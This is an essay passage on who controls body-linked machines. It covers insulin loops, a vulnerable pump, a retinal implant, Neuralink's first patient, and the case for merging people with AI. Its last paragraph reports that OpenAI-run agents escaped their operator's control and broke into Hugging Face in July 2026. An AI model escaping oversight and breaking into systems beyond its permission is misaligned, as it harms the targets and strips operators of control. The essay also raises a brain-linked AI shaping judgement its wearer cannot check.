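An implant manufacturer could prepare for its own failure by depositing its designs and software with an independent body, which would release them if the company stopped providing support. It could also set aside money for repairs when it sells each device. Neither measure requires the company to let wearers modify anything while it is in business, so preferring a locked design is not a good reason to refuse.

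### Merging people with AI

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued that people should merge with AI to avoid being left behind. On this view, AI systems will become far more capable than people, who exchange information with computers very slowly because they have to type, speak and read. A fast connection to the brain would make the AI an extension of the person, so people would take part in its decisions and its actions would continue to serve human aims.

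Insulin-dosing systems that their wearers modify are some evidence that close integration with a machine need not make people helpless. These systems act on the body day and night, and wearers can benefit from them while keeping a real say in what they do. The wearer chooses the target and the limits, can read the program, and can switch to manual dosing.

Wearers keep this control by setting limits in advance and checking the results, which they can do on an ordinary phone without a fast connection. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day, and Loop is meant to spare the wearer from responding to them. The wearer's part can become harder as the system takes over more. Lal and colleagues observe that people who no longer announce meals may forget to tell the system about exercise, because they so rarely have to tell it anything. A person linked to an AI that made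 thousands of decisions a second would follow a much smaller share of them.

Having a device on or in the body does not in itself give a person control over it. A stranger with a radio could have taken over the old Medtronic pumps while people were wearing them, and people with the Argus II implanted in their eyes could not keep it working. Neuralink's first patient, who is paralysed and received his implant in January 2024, was dependent in a milder way. In the following weeks, some of the implant's fine threads came out of his brain tissue, and he lost some of his control over a computer cursor. He had to rely on Neuralink's engineers, who restored it by changing the software.

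A brain implant is also harder to check than an insulin system. Somebody who doubts an insulin system can measure their glucose with a separate finger-prick meter, then take the pump off in seconds. But very low glucose causes confusion just when the wearer most needs to act, which is one reason the system has to cut off insulin automatically. The problem would be much worse with an AI that influenced its wearer's thoughts. The wearer would have to decide whether to trust or change the system using judgement that the system was helping to shape, and might not notice if that judgement had shifted. Insulin studies don't test anything like this, so their good results shouldn't reassure anyone about it.

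Even full control of an implant would give its wearer no power over other people's AI. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 weren't linked to a person, and OpenAI, which was running them, had lost control of them. A fast link between a security engineer's brain and an AI might have helped Hugging Face read its logs sooner, but it would not by itself have stopped the agents.
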